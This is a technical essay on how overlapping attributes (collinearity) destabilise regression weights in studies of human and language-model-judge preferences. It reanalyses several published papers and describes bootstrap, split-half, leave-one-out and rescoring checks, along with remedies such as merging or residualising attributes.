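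They also don't address the other two causes. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the human labels for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94. With just those two attributes, that would mean a VIF of 8.6 without any language-model scoring. The human raters may have had a halo effect of their own, but the labels would also correlate without one, because an incorrect answer is rarely much help. A judge that agrees with those labels will produce strongly correlated scores however the prompts are arranged.

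In the preference model that Go and colleagues built, a language-model judge scored each attribute in a separate call. Most of the correlations between the scores were still positive, probably in part because attributes such as helpfulness and factuality overlap.

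## What happened to the coefficients in published models

Go and colleagues fitted their regression twice to the same human choices from HH-RLHF, once with attribute scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL. If the weights depended only on what people value, the two columns below would be nearly identical. The table labels attributes named after flaws by the good end of their scale.

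| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
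| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

When the judge changes, helpfulness drops from first place to ninth, readability drops from fourth to last and its coefficient turns negative, and context rises from tenth to first. Go and colleagues describe the two rankings as generally consistent apart from a few features. The rank correlation between them is 0.27, or 0.71 without those three attributes. Detail and factuality rank second and third under both judges, so their coefficients are the most likely to reflect something about the annotators.

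The paper gives no standard errors, but chance is unlikely to explain the three biggest changes, which are between 0.21 and 0.38. Even with a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 10, the standard error would be only about 0.045 for each weight and about 0.06 for the difference between two independent estimates.

Differences in how well the language models score responses could explain much of this, because poor helpfulness scores will reduce the weight on helpfulness even if no attributes overlap. In a separate test, each preference model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. The GPT-3.5 version's picks won 81% of the time, in a single trial, and the Flan-T5-XL version's won 74%. Smaller versions of Flan-T5 did steadily worse.

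Overlap affects where the lost credit goes. If several scores partly measure general quality, the most accurate of them gets the largest share, and for Flan-T5-XL that may have been the context score. Length offers a small clue, because it's the only attribute that doesn't depend on the judge. Its weight still changed from 0.101 to 0.075, which must be due to the other attributes or to the penalty. (Go and colleagues don't say which penalty each model ended up with.)

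The attributes "easy to understand" and "easy to read and not too technical" are close to synonyms. With Flan-T5-XL, their weights are 0.124 and −0.120, so a response that is one standard deviation better on both gains only 0.004 in log-odds, compared with 0.253 with GPT-3.5. Suppression often gives near-duplicates opposite weights like these, although the annotators may also have liked clear replies with some technical content. The sum of all fourteen weights is much more stable, at 1.28 with GPT-3.5 and 1.31 with Flan-T5-XL.

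Go and colleagues also tested how many attributes the Flan-T5-XL model needed. They ranked the attributes by weight, moved helpfulness to the front and kept only the top of the list. The model's picks won 70.7% of comparisons with helpfulness alone, 75.4% with six attributes and 74.2% with all fourteen, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. The paper suggests that overlap might explain why fourteen did worse than six, but that gap is well within the margin of error. Overlap more plausibly explains why the other eight attributes brought no visible gain.

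Helpfulness alone did about as well as the full model with fourteen attributes, and the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. But helpfulness ranks only ninth in the full model, with a weight of 0.037, so anyone who pruned the list by weight would have dropped it early.

### A negative weight from one judge out of three

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) make a similar comparison and report the VIFs. Their data are 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions, written by 79 students at a Spanish university. Instructors graded each answer from 0 to 10, and three language models scored it on several criteria, each giving all its scores in one output. Zhao and colleagues used three of those scores to predict the instructor's grade by ordinary least squares.

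The model predicts a grade for a single answer, not a choice between two responses, and it uses raw scores rather than score differences. Easy questions may therefore account for some of the overlap among the scores.

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3.2 weight | VIF | Qwen-flash weight | VIF | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite weight | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy | 1.08 | 15.1 | 0.75 | 44.6 | 0.61 | 17.3 |
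| Justification and reasoning | 0.18 | 14.1 | 0.38 | 41.1 | 0.31 | 14.6 |
| Terminology and clarity | −0.12 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 0.16 | 7.1 |

All the weights are statistically significant except Qwen's 0.02. The regressions explain 61% to 64% of the variation in grades. (The weights must be in the original units. If they were standardised, DeepSeek's would imply that its regression explained more than 90%.)

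Terminology scores from all three judges correlate positively with the instructors' grades, at 0.65 to 0.76, but their regression weight is negative with DeepSeek, close to zero with Qwen and positive with Gemini. All three regressions use the same grades, so the differences can't come from how much the instructors cared about terminology.

The attribute with the negative weight has the lowest VIF in the table, while all six attributes with VIFs above 14 have positive weights. The sign of a weight also depends on how strongly each attribute correlates with the outcome, which a VIF doesn't measure.

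DeepSeek's negative weight on terminology results from a small difference in correlations. A VIF of 3.4 means that the other two scores together predict its terminology score with a correlation of 0.84. Those two scores correlate with the grades at about 0.79, so overlap alone would give terminology a correlation of about 0.84 × 0.79 = 0.66 with the grades. The actual correlation is slightly lower, at 0.65, so the weight is negative. Coverage and justification overlap much more, but they correlate almost equally with the grades, so neither has a lower correlation than overlap alone would give.

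Zhao and colleagues interpret the negative weight as suppression. Its p-value of 0.001 implies a standard error of about 0.04 and makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation. But ordinary least squares treats the answers as independent, and each student wrote about 38 on average, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

As in the model by Go and colleagues, the sum of the weights is more stable than the individual weights. The three weights add up to 1.14 with DeepSeek, 1.15 with Qwen and 1.08 with Gemini, so an answer that scores one point higher on all three attributes gets nearly the same increase in predicted grade with each judge. The ratio of the coverage weight to the justification weight is much less stable, at 6 to 1 with DeepSeek and 2 to 1 with the other judges.

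### Detail counted twice

Duplicate attributes can also get into a model when software writes the list. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) aimed to replace hand-picked attributes like those of Go and colleagues with automatically discovered ones. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred responses with five others and proposed five features that set it apart. The researchers clustered the proposals to remove duplicates, then selected the 50 features that most helped Llama 3.1 8B predict the text of the responses. GPT-4o then scored responses from 1 to 10 on each feature, with five features in each prompt, and a linear model combined the scores.

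On SHP, the dataset of Reddit posts and replies, two of the three largest weights belong to these features:

| Feature | A score of 1 means | A score of 10 means | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides minimal detail and context | Comprehensive detail and context | Extremely minimal detail and context | −0.172 |
| Is longer and more detailed | Brief, lacks detail | Extremely long, highly detailed | 0.170 |

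The two scales are nearly opposite. A short, bare reply should score high on the first and low on the second, so both weights reflect that people tend to prefer more detail. Each weight is smaller than the largest in the model, 0.217 for "conveys surprise or unexpectedness". If the scores are standardised and exactly opposite, a single detail score would have a weight of 0.34, easily the largest. If their correlation were −0.8, the combined weight would still be about 0.32.

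The selection method probably favours such pairs. When Llama predicts a response, its prompt lists only the features that are true of that response. "Minimal detail" therefore helps it predict short replies and "longer and more detailed" long ones, so the method can select both. If the features were scored on a ten-point scale, though, either one alone would describe both kinds of reply.

On HH-RLHF, one feature seems to have received most of the weight for detail. The list of 50 features includes "is longer and more detailed", "is longer and more comprehensive", "lacks specific details or context" and "provides detailed explanations and examples". Only the last of these is among the ten largest weights, at 0.197. The other three must have weights smaller than the tenth-largest, 0.079, if they were in the final model at all, since Bravansky and colleagues left out features whose scores varied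 little. Those small weights don't mean that people are indifferent to length or detail.

None of this is visible in the accuracy figures. The model with 50 automatic features predicted 68.1% of choices on HH-RLHF and 67.9% on SHP, compared with 68.9% and 65.9% for a model with Go and colleagues' attributes.

### Merging reasoning and nuance

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) checked for overlap between attributes before choosing a statistical model. They used 7,960 English conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models and rated up to four alternative responses on a 100-point slider. The attribute scores come from Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is, for example, toxic or compassionate. The API is a classifier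 rather than a prompted language model, but collinearity affects a regression the same way whatever produces the scores.

The researchers found high VIFs for toxicity, reasoning and nuance. They dealt with the high VIF for toxicity by dropping several narrower measures, such as severe toxicity and identity attack, which had very low values and were strongly correlated with one another. Reasoning and nuance correlated at around 0.9, which by itself would give each a VIF of 5.3. Their definitions are also similar. Reasoning means making specific or well-reasoned points, and nuance means including several points of view or adding useful detail.

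Before merging the two attributes, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested whether their effects differed. They refitted the model with "de-trended" versions, intended to isolate the independent part of each attribute, and got roughly equal coefficients. That supports treating the attributes alike, but at a correlation of 0.9 the refit could easily have missed a real difference.

They then multiplied the two probabilities to make one variable, which "fixed the VIFs". Its coefficient for predicting which response got the highest rating is 1.036, with a standard error of 0.090, the strongest evidence for any attribute in that model. An increase of 0.1 in the product multiplies the odds of coming first by e^0.1036, or about 1.11. (The paper reports an 18% increase because it takes a tenth of the effect of a full one-unit rise.)

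The merged coefficient can't show whether people value reasoning more than nuance. Its unit is also hard to interpret, because the merged variable is the product of two probabilities and is high only when both are high. Raising both from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the product from 0.25 to 0.36, while raising only one increases it to 0.30.

After the merger, the signs of some coefficients still depended on which outcome was being predicted. Toxicity has a coefficient of 0.729 for predicting which response came first and −0.659 for predicting the logarithm of the rating. Curiosity's coefficients are 0.324 and −0.159. The people, responses and classifier scores are the same for both outcomes, and all four effects are significant by the study's own threshold.

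Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that reducing ratings to a choice may lose important details. The prompt may also contribute, since a provocative question could lead to several toxic responses that all get low ratings. This would affect the rating model but not the model of which response was chosen. Both models adjust for each conversation, which should remove some of this effect. The two models gave different answers about whether people dislike toxicity, even though the VIFs were low.

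### What the priors did

The PRISM regressions are Bayesian, but their priors have a standard deviation of one million, so they barely constrain the weights. Two other Bayesian studies used much tighter Laplace priors, which correspond to the lasso, and set the scale b by testing predictions on held-out pairs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied 29 properties of paired responses from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models. GPT-4-Turbo rated both responses from 0 to 3, with most of the properties in the same prompt. The researchers kept only the direction of each difference in ratings, coded as +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted a separate model for each type of request, such as code, advice or creative writing. Most types had 400 pairs and two had 820.

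Sharma and colleagues put all 15,000 of their pairs into a single model. Their prior looks ten times as strict, with b = 0.01 instead of 0.1. Its effect relative to the data is actually weaker. For an attribute that is uncorrelated with the others and differs in half the pairs, a Laplace prior pulls a large weight towards zero by roughly

(1/b) / (n × 0.25 × 0.5)

where n is the number of pairs, 0.25 is the information from a close contest and 0.5 is the share of pairs that differ.

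| Study | Pairs per fit | Scale b | Pull in log-odds | Pull in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, most request types | 360 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, two largest types | 738 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 15,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how far the pull would move a 50% chance of winning. Li, Zhou and colleagues report many preferences within 5 points of 50%, so the prior may have removed much of an attribute's effect. A small weight in their results is therefore weak evidence that people are indifferent. Like the lasso, the prior also affects how overlapping attributes share credit.

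Li, Zhou and colleagues averaged ten fits "to reduce instability", leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, so each fit uses 360 or 738 pairs. Any two of these fits share eight ninths of their pairs, so the average is close to what one fit to all the pairs would give, and most of the sampling error remains. With 400 pairs, no prior and uncorrelated attributes, a weight would have a standard error of about 0.14, or 3.5 percentage points. Collinearity would increase it.

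The paper includes a chart of the correlations between properties, but it reports no VIFs and makes no correction for overlap. Its limitations section mentions that the model assumes each property influences the preference independently, meaning that the effect of one property doesn't depend on another. This is a separate issue from collinearity, because two properties can have independent effects and still be too closely correlated for a regression to separate those effects.

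One of the paper's main conclusions is that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. All else equal, people had a 63% chance of preferring the response with fewer severe errors, and GPT-4-Turbo had a 76% chance. For minor errors, the figures were 49% and 50%.

The comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because the model also identified the errors. If it wrongly identifies a serious error in a response, that error will often count against the response in its own verdict, but people have no reason to mark the response down for it. This strengthens the fitted effect of errors for GPT-4-Turbo and weakens it for people. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors the model had identified. People may well be more tolerant of errors, but the 13-point gap probably overstates the difference.

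### The weight on matching the user's views

Sharma and colleagues checked for overlap more thoroughly. Bayesian fitting produces thousands of plausible sets of weights, and they calculated the correlation between each pair of weights across those sets. Overlap between two attributes makes this correlation negative.

The strongest correlation, about −0.3, was between agreeing with views the user states and agreeing with views the user only implies. Sharma and colleagues considered the separate weights unreliable "due to collinearity" and reported a combined effect. Their appendix lists 24 features because it counts the two separately, while the main text lists 23. They concluded that they had enough data to estimate the effects of individual features.

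A tight prior makes this check less sensitive. Suppose two features correlate at 0.8, each differs in half of the 15,000 pairs, and the prior is normal with the same spread as the paper's prior. The correlation between the two weights would be −0.8 without the prior but −0.22 with it, because the prior adds separate information about each weight. A Laplace prior has this effect mainly on weights near zero. Weak correlations between small weights are therefore poor evidence that the features don't overlap.

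They also refitted the model six times, each time leaving out a sixth of the data, and found consistent trends. Any two of these fits share four fifths of their pairs, so this is an easier test than comparing separate halves. In another set of refits, they removed one feature at a time. Individual effects changed, but matching the user's views remained one of the strongest predictors. In some of these refits, sounding authoritative was the strongest.

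The ranking isn't quite a fair comparison, because the combined effect appears to add the weights of two features, while other related features are ranked separately. Friendly, polite and empathetic are three entries, as are informative, rigorous and better supported. Adding up the weights within those groups might change the order. The evidence that matching the user's views has a positive effect is stronger than the evidence for its rank.

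A positive effect still doesn't show that people like flattery, because a good answer will often agree with a user who is right. The judge had to say which response agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true. The regression includes truthfulness, but that can fully separate flattery from agreement with a correct user only if GPT-4 scores truthfulness accurately.

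Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how strongly each response agreed with it. They then counted how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable, rather than fitting a joint regression.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in percentage points |
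|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time. This matches the direction of their result. But the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, which suggests that part of the original weight reflects a preference for agreement when the user is right.

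The pattern differs in other data. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of this difference to who the annotators were and what they had to judge. Collinearity doesn't affect their gaps, because the calculation includes no other attributes. For the same reason, the gaps include the effect of anything else that tends to accompany agreement, such as a friendlier tone.

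## Whether coefficients survive refitting

Refitting a model on different data tests whether its coefficients are stable. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues refitted their sycophancy model, any two fits shared four fifths of their pairs, so the weights could differ only a little. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues used a harder test, fitting the same model to separate halves of the data.

Most of their weights describe language-model judges rather than people. For each judge, a logistic regression with a ridge penalty predicts the judge's overall verdicts from its answers on 87 attributes. This analysis covers 19 of the 21 judges. It excludes two small Qwen models because they chose the second response about 80% of the time, regardless of the order in which the responses appeared.

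The attribute list has many near-synonyms, such as depth, explanatory depth, detail level and elaboration. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that correlated predictors affect the coefficients, but they report neither variance inflation factors nor correlations between attributes, so readers can't tell how severe the collinearity is.

### Repeatable weights in the pooled data

With all 50,013 pairs, each judge's weights on the 87 attributes were similar between the two halves, with correlations ranging from 0.837 to 0.973 across judges.

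Weights fitted to the whole dataset should be more reliable than that. Suppose each half gives the true weights plus independent noise. If T is the variance of the true weights across attributes and E is the variance of the noise, the halves correlate at r = T/(T + E). Doubling the number of pairs halves E, so the reliability of the full fit is

T/(T + E/2) = 2r/(1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, and it gives split-half reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986.

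A few large weights can produce most of such a correlation. Suppose five attributes have a weight of 4 in both halves, and the weights of the other 82 are noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weights in the two halves then correlate at 0.91, the same as the average uncorrected figure in *JudgeProfile*, although the order of the 82 smaller weights is random.

The real weights are also very uneven. On a scale where the average size is 1, harmfulness has a size of 5.4, final-answer correctness 3.9 and depth 0.27, the smallest. But when a judge identified one response as having more depth, that response typically matched the reference label 65% of the time. Explanatory depth, elaboration and detail level have weights of 0.49 to 0.65. Credit splitting would produce this pattern, but so would judges that give depth little weight in their own verdicts.

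### Much weaker results from single sources

The 50,013 pairs come from 17 sources. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights to one source at a time, the split-half figures fell to between 0.193 and 0.780. They call these figures ceilings because noise in the weights limits how strongly two judges' weights can correlate.

They don't say whether the ceilings include the Spearman–Brown correction. If not, the corrected range would be 0.32 to 0.88. If so, the halves correlated at only 0.11 to 0.64.

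The same reasoning can predict the effect of a smaller sample. The table gives predictions based on the average pooled correlation of 0.908, assuming that only the number of pairs changes.

| Source | Pairs | Predicted, uncorrected | Predicted, corrected | Reported ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 617 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| IF-RewardBench | 807 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.193 |
| Three sources | about 2,500 each | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.410 to 0.525 |
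| Eight sources | 4,000 each | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.384 to 0.780 |
| RewardBench | 4,481 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.702 |

Sample size therefore explains much of the drop. A model with 87 overlapping attributes is likely to give unstable weights when fitted to a few thousand pairs, even if it is stable when fitted to 50,000.

Size doesn't explain why sources with 4,000 pairs differ so much. The summarisation source has a ceiling of only 0.395, perhaps because its attribute scores are mostly zeros. Even when two judges preferred the same summary, both gave a definite answer to only 15% of the attribute questions, compared with 31% for MT-Bench.

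MT-Bench has the highest ceiling, but this may be misleading. Its 4,000 pairs cover only 80 questions, an average of 50 pairs per question, so a random split puts the same questions in both halves. Weights that reflect a judge's reaction to those particular questions would therefore look reliable.

### A simulation with identical priorities

The judges' fitted weights have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.609. To test whether noise could explain this, Cao and colleagues simulated judges with identical priorities. They gave all 19 judges the same true weights, set to the average of the fitted ones, but kept each judge's real attribute answers. They then generated new verdicts from the model and refitted the weights, and repeated this 20 times.

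In the simulation, the refitted weights correlated at 0.944 between judges, far above the 0.609 for the real weights. The simulation keeps the overlap in the real attribute answers, so its results already include the extra noise that collinearity causes. This gap rules out the idea that the judges follow one common formula and differ only by chance. For 85 of the 87 attributes, all except depth and friendliness, the real weights also varied more between judges than in 95% of the simulations.

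Rankings were less stable. The average rank correlation between judges was 0.847 even with identical true weights, so small differences in rank can be noise despite the large sample.

The simulation doesn't test for errors in the attribute scores, because its verdicts depend on exactly the answers the judges recorded. A real verdict may depend on impressions that those answers capture badly. Two judges with the same priorities could then receive different weights if one answers more reliably about correctness and the other about clarity.

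Cao and colleagues partly address this by refitting every judge's verdicts to one shared set of scores, the majority answer on each attribute. The weights still correlated at only 0.575. But the majority answer may be close to one judge's impression of clarity, for example, and far from another's, so differences in measurement could still explain the low correlation.

### Swapping the weights

Cao and colleagues kept each judge's own attribute answers but replaced its 87 weights with Qwen3.5-27B's. Accuracy fell only from 0.822 to 0.799, even though the weights differ so much between judges. When they instead kept the weights and replaced the attribute answers, accuracy fell to 0.739. They caution that the two swaps are not equally large changes, so the figures don't show whether the weights or the answers matter more to a judge.

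Suppose the attributes were uncorrelated and equally variable. Weights that correlate at 0.609 would then give weighted sums that correlate at roughly 0.61, and the swap would lower accuracy to about 0.67. The observed 0.799 implies that the sums correlate at about 0.95. (Both calculations treat the sums as normally distributed.)

The choice of donor probably helped. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the other judges' overall choices more often than any other judge did, so its weights may also be closer to theirs than the average judge's are. Cao and colleagues tried no other donor and measured accuracy on the data used to fit the weights.

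Statisticians have long known that quite different weights can predict almost equally well. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, explains this "flat maximum" effect with a short proof. Take two weighted sums of standardised attributes, with weights v_i and w_j that are never negative and add up to 1. Neither sum can have a variance above 1, so their correlation is at least their covariance:

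corr ≥ Σ_i Σ_j v_i w_j r_ij

where r_ij is the correlation between attributes i and j. If one sum uses equal weights, the right-hand side cannot be lower than the smallest row average in the correlation matrix. With five attributes that all correlate at 0.8, every row averages 0.84. Even a model that uses only one attribute must therefore correlate at 0.84 or more with a model that weights all five equally. (The exact figure is 0.92.)

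The proof doesn't cover *JudgeProfile* directly, because some of its weights are negative, but a further experiment on held-out pairs shows a similar effect. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to reference labels for four judges, then refitted them with only the six attributes that had the largest weights. Dropping the other 81 attributes reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, but the cosine similarity between the refitted weights and the full set was only 0.57 to 0.60.

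Stable predictions are weak evidence of stable coefficients. Go and colleagues trained two versions of their preference model on separate sets of 10,000 pairs and used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses. The two versions scored the chosen responses much more similarly than two ordinary preference models did. They attribute this to the small number of coefficients, but they compared only the scores, so the coefficients could have differed considerably between the two versions.

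### Why a large sample and a penalty are not a cure

The pooled weights in *JudgeProfile* are much the same when fitted to each half of the data, which partly supports the view that collinearity stops mattering with enough data and a ridge penalty.

Most of that stability probably comes from the sample size. Cao and colleagues set the penalty at C = 1, which in common software adds half the sum of squared weights to the total prediction loss over all pairs. This penalty does not grow with the number of pairs, so per pair it is 62 times weaker in the pooled fit than in the fit to IF-RewardBench. Suppose an attribute has a VIF of 10 and a definite score in 40% of pairs, and the choices have an average variance of 0.12. The penalty would then shrink its weight by roughly 0.4% in the pooled fit and 20% in the smaller one.

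More data only brings the fitted coefficients closer to their population values. If errors in the judge's correctness score shift credit from correctness to detail, they do so in both halves of the data, so the misplaced credit looks reliable. The superconductor study found the same with suppression, where larger samples made it more certain that similar features had coefficients with opposite signs.

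A strong penalty makes weights repeatable, but partly because it applies the same rule for dividing credit in every fit. Ridge regression gives two attributes with identical scores equal weights in every sample, regardless of how much people value each one.

It can also make the VIFs look harmless. In ordinary regression, a combination of attributes with variance λ contributes to a VIF in proportion to 1/λ, which can be enormous. Sharma, Liu and colleagues use a version for ridge regression in which 1/λ becomes

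λ/(λ + α)²

where α is the strength of the penalty. This is never more than 1/(4α), so with α = 0.1 no attribute can have a VIF above 2.5, even if it has an exact duplicate. In seven datasets, on subjects as different as wine quality and online news, the largest VIF stayed close to the limit over a wide range of penalties. A low VIF after ridge therefore mainly reflects the analyst's choice of α.

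No choice of penalty is obviously right. Sharma, Liu and colleagues found that α = 0.1 greatly reduced the scatter of the weights in samples of 810 superconductors and still predicted well. But other penalties can give different weights with the same accuracy, as in their glass study.

### How to run the checks

A bootstrap measures how much the weights depend on the particular pairs in the sample:

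1. Draw pairs at random, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. If several pairs share a prompt, draw whole prompts instead.
2. Refit the model, including any step that chooses the penalty, and record all the weights.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. Sharma, Liu and colleagues used 500 repetitions.
4. For each attribute, calculate the standard deviation of its weights and how often the sign changes. Do the same for the sum of the weights on near-synonyms.

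If two weights move in opposite directions across bootstrap refits while their sum barely changes, collinearity is the likely cause. The bootstrap cannot detect judge error or suppression that is present in every sample. It can also make a penalised model look too certain, because ridge splits weight between duplicate attributes the same way in every refit.

A split-half check is quicker to report, because it reduces the comparison to one number:

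1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all the pairs from a prompt together.
2. Fit the model to each half, with the attributes on the same scale in both.
3. Correlate the two sets of weights, using both the values and the ranks.
4. Repeat with new splits, average the correlations and apply the Spearman–Brown correction. Report the uncorrected figure as well.

Comparing weights fitted on two halves of the data detects the same sampling noise as the bootstrap and misses the same errors. Plotting one half's weights against the other's is also useful, because a few large weights can hide differences between the halves in the rest.

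Leaving out one attribute shows where its credit goes. Remove the attribute, refit the model on the same pairs, and record the change in accuracy and in every other weight. In ordinary linear regression without a penalty, removing attribute k changes the weight on attribute j to

b_j + b_k × d_j

where d_j is the weight on j in a regression that predicts k from all the remaining attributes. In the earlier example, detail and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 and have weights of −0.11 and 0.89. Removing helpfulness changes detail's weight to −0.11 + 0.89 × 0.85, or 0.65.

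Removing an attribute changes the other weights in proportion to its own weight, b_k, so removing one with a tiny weight changes them little even if it overlaps heavily with others. A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that people are indifferent to the removed attribute, because its near-synonyms may supply much of the same information. Removing the whole group of near-synonyms tests whether the quality they share matters. None of these refits can show which set of weights is right.

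Rescoring by a second judge is the only one of the four checks that changes the attribute scores:

1. Have another language model score the same responses with the same definitions, and keep the preference labels unchanged.
2. Fit each judge's scores to both halves of the data with the same penalty.
3. Correlate the first judge's weights from one half with the second judge's weights from the other half.
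4. Compare this figure with the correlation between each judge's own two halves.

Using opposite halves matters because two fits to the same labels share some sampling noise. If each judge's weights are similar across halves but differ from the other judge's, the weights depend on which judge did the scoring. When Go and colleagues changed the scoring model, helpfulness moved from first place to ninth, which suggests that this can happen.

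The shared-score refit in *JudgeProfile* is a similar check. It keeps each judge's verdicts but replaces the judge's own attribute answers with the majority's. The table gives average weights over the 19 judges, scaled so that each judge's average weight has size 1.

| Attribute | Majority scores | Judge's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy quality | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.26 | 4.29 |
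| Calibration | 3.26 | 1.92 |
| Following instructions | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| Harmfulness | −2.54 | −5.71 |

The judges appear to weight correctness more than twice as heavily as calibration when the model is fitted to their own scores, but equally when it is fitted to the majority's scores. All five coefficients keep their signs, so their directions are better supported than their ratios. Agreement after rescoring can still be misleading, because two language models may share a halo effect or misunderstand an attribute in the same way.

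## Remedies and what each one costs

Several methods give steadier estimates when attributes overlap, but most of them change what the estimates mean. To learn more about the original question, a researcher needs data in which one attribute varies while the others stay constant.

The calculations below again use detail and helpfulness, which have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. Detail has a correlation of 0.65 with preference, and helpfulness 0.80. When both are included in a least-squares regression, detail gets a weight of −0.11 and helpfulness 0.89, and together they explain 64.3% of the variance in preference.

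### Dropping or merging attributes

If the analyst drops helpfulness, detail's weight becomes 0.65 and the explained variance falls to 42.2%. This weight is useful for judging whether people tend to prefer the more detailed response when helpfulness varies as it usually does, but not whether they like detail for its own sake. Dropping detail instead barely reduces the explained variance, because helpfulness alone explains 64.0%.

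The name of an attribute that stays in the model can be misleading, because its weight may also reflect an attribute that was removed. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, give an example from research interviews. They measured surprisal, which is high when a text's words are unexpected, as an average per word because the total rises with the length of the answer. In their first model, length had a weight of 0.048, and average surprisal had a weight of 0.009, which was not statistically significant. When they replaced both with total surprisal, it received a weight of 0.041, and the model fitted just as well. Someone who saw only the second model might conclude that unexpected words make an answer valuable.

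Merging keeps both attributes but gives them one shared weight. If the analyst averages the standardised scores for detail and helpfulness, each effectively gets a weight of 0.39, and the explained variance falls to 56.8%. The merged weight describes how people respond to what the two scores have in common. Merging is a good choice when two attributes are names for the same quality, as the PRISM study assumed for reasoning and nuance, but a poor one for detail and helpfulness because the difference between their scores also predicts preferences.

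### Reporting the sum for a group

An analyst can leave the model alone and report the total weight of a group of overlapping attributes. The variance of the total is

Var(b₁ + b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) + 2 Cov(b₁, b₂)

Suppose an unpenalized logistic regression on 2,000 pairs gives helpfulness a weight of 0.40 and detail a weight of 0.10. The score differences for the two attributes correlate at 0.95, and most of the comparisons are close.

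| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| Detail | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

The interval for the sum is so narrow because the covariance is strongly negative. A reader can't calculate this interval from the two standard errors alone. Adding the variances and ignoring the covariance would give an interval of 0.10 to 0.90.

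The sum of the two attributes' weights is the increase in log-odds when a response leads by one standard deviation on both. For closely related attributes, this is also the most common comparison in the data. However, the sum can't show which attribute matters. The analyst should group attributes by their definitions before seeing any weights, because a convenient grouping can put almost any quality at the top of a ranking. If two scales run in opposite directions, like "minimal detail" and "longer and more detailed", the analyst needs to reverse one before adding the weights.

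Sums for groups of different sizes are hard to compare, because a response is much less likely to lead by one standard deviation on each of five loosely related attributes than on a single attribute.

### Residualising one attribute on another

An analyst can residualise detail on helpfulness by predicting detail from helpfulness and replacing the detail score with the prediction error. The new score is uncorrelated with helpfulness, so the collinearity seems to be gone. In *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) found at least a dozen uses of this method in three leading psychology journals in 2012. Some researchers applied it whenever two predictors correlated above 0.3, while others used a threshold of 0.5.

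The algebra shows what happens to the weights. For standardised attributes with correlation r,

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = b₁(x₁ − r x₂) + (b₂ + r b₁)x₂

The residualised attribute keeps its joint weight, b₁. Residualising assigns all the predictive power the two attributes share to the other attribute, so that attribute's weight changes to what it would be if it were the only one in the model.

| Model | Weight on detail | Weight on helpfulness |
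|---|---|---|
| Each attribute alone | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Both together | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Detail residualised on helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness residualised on detail | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The last three rows make identical predictions. Detail's weight is either −0.11 or 0.65, depending only on which attribute the analyst chose to residualise.

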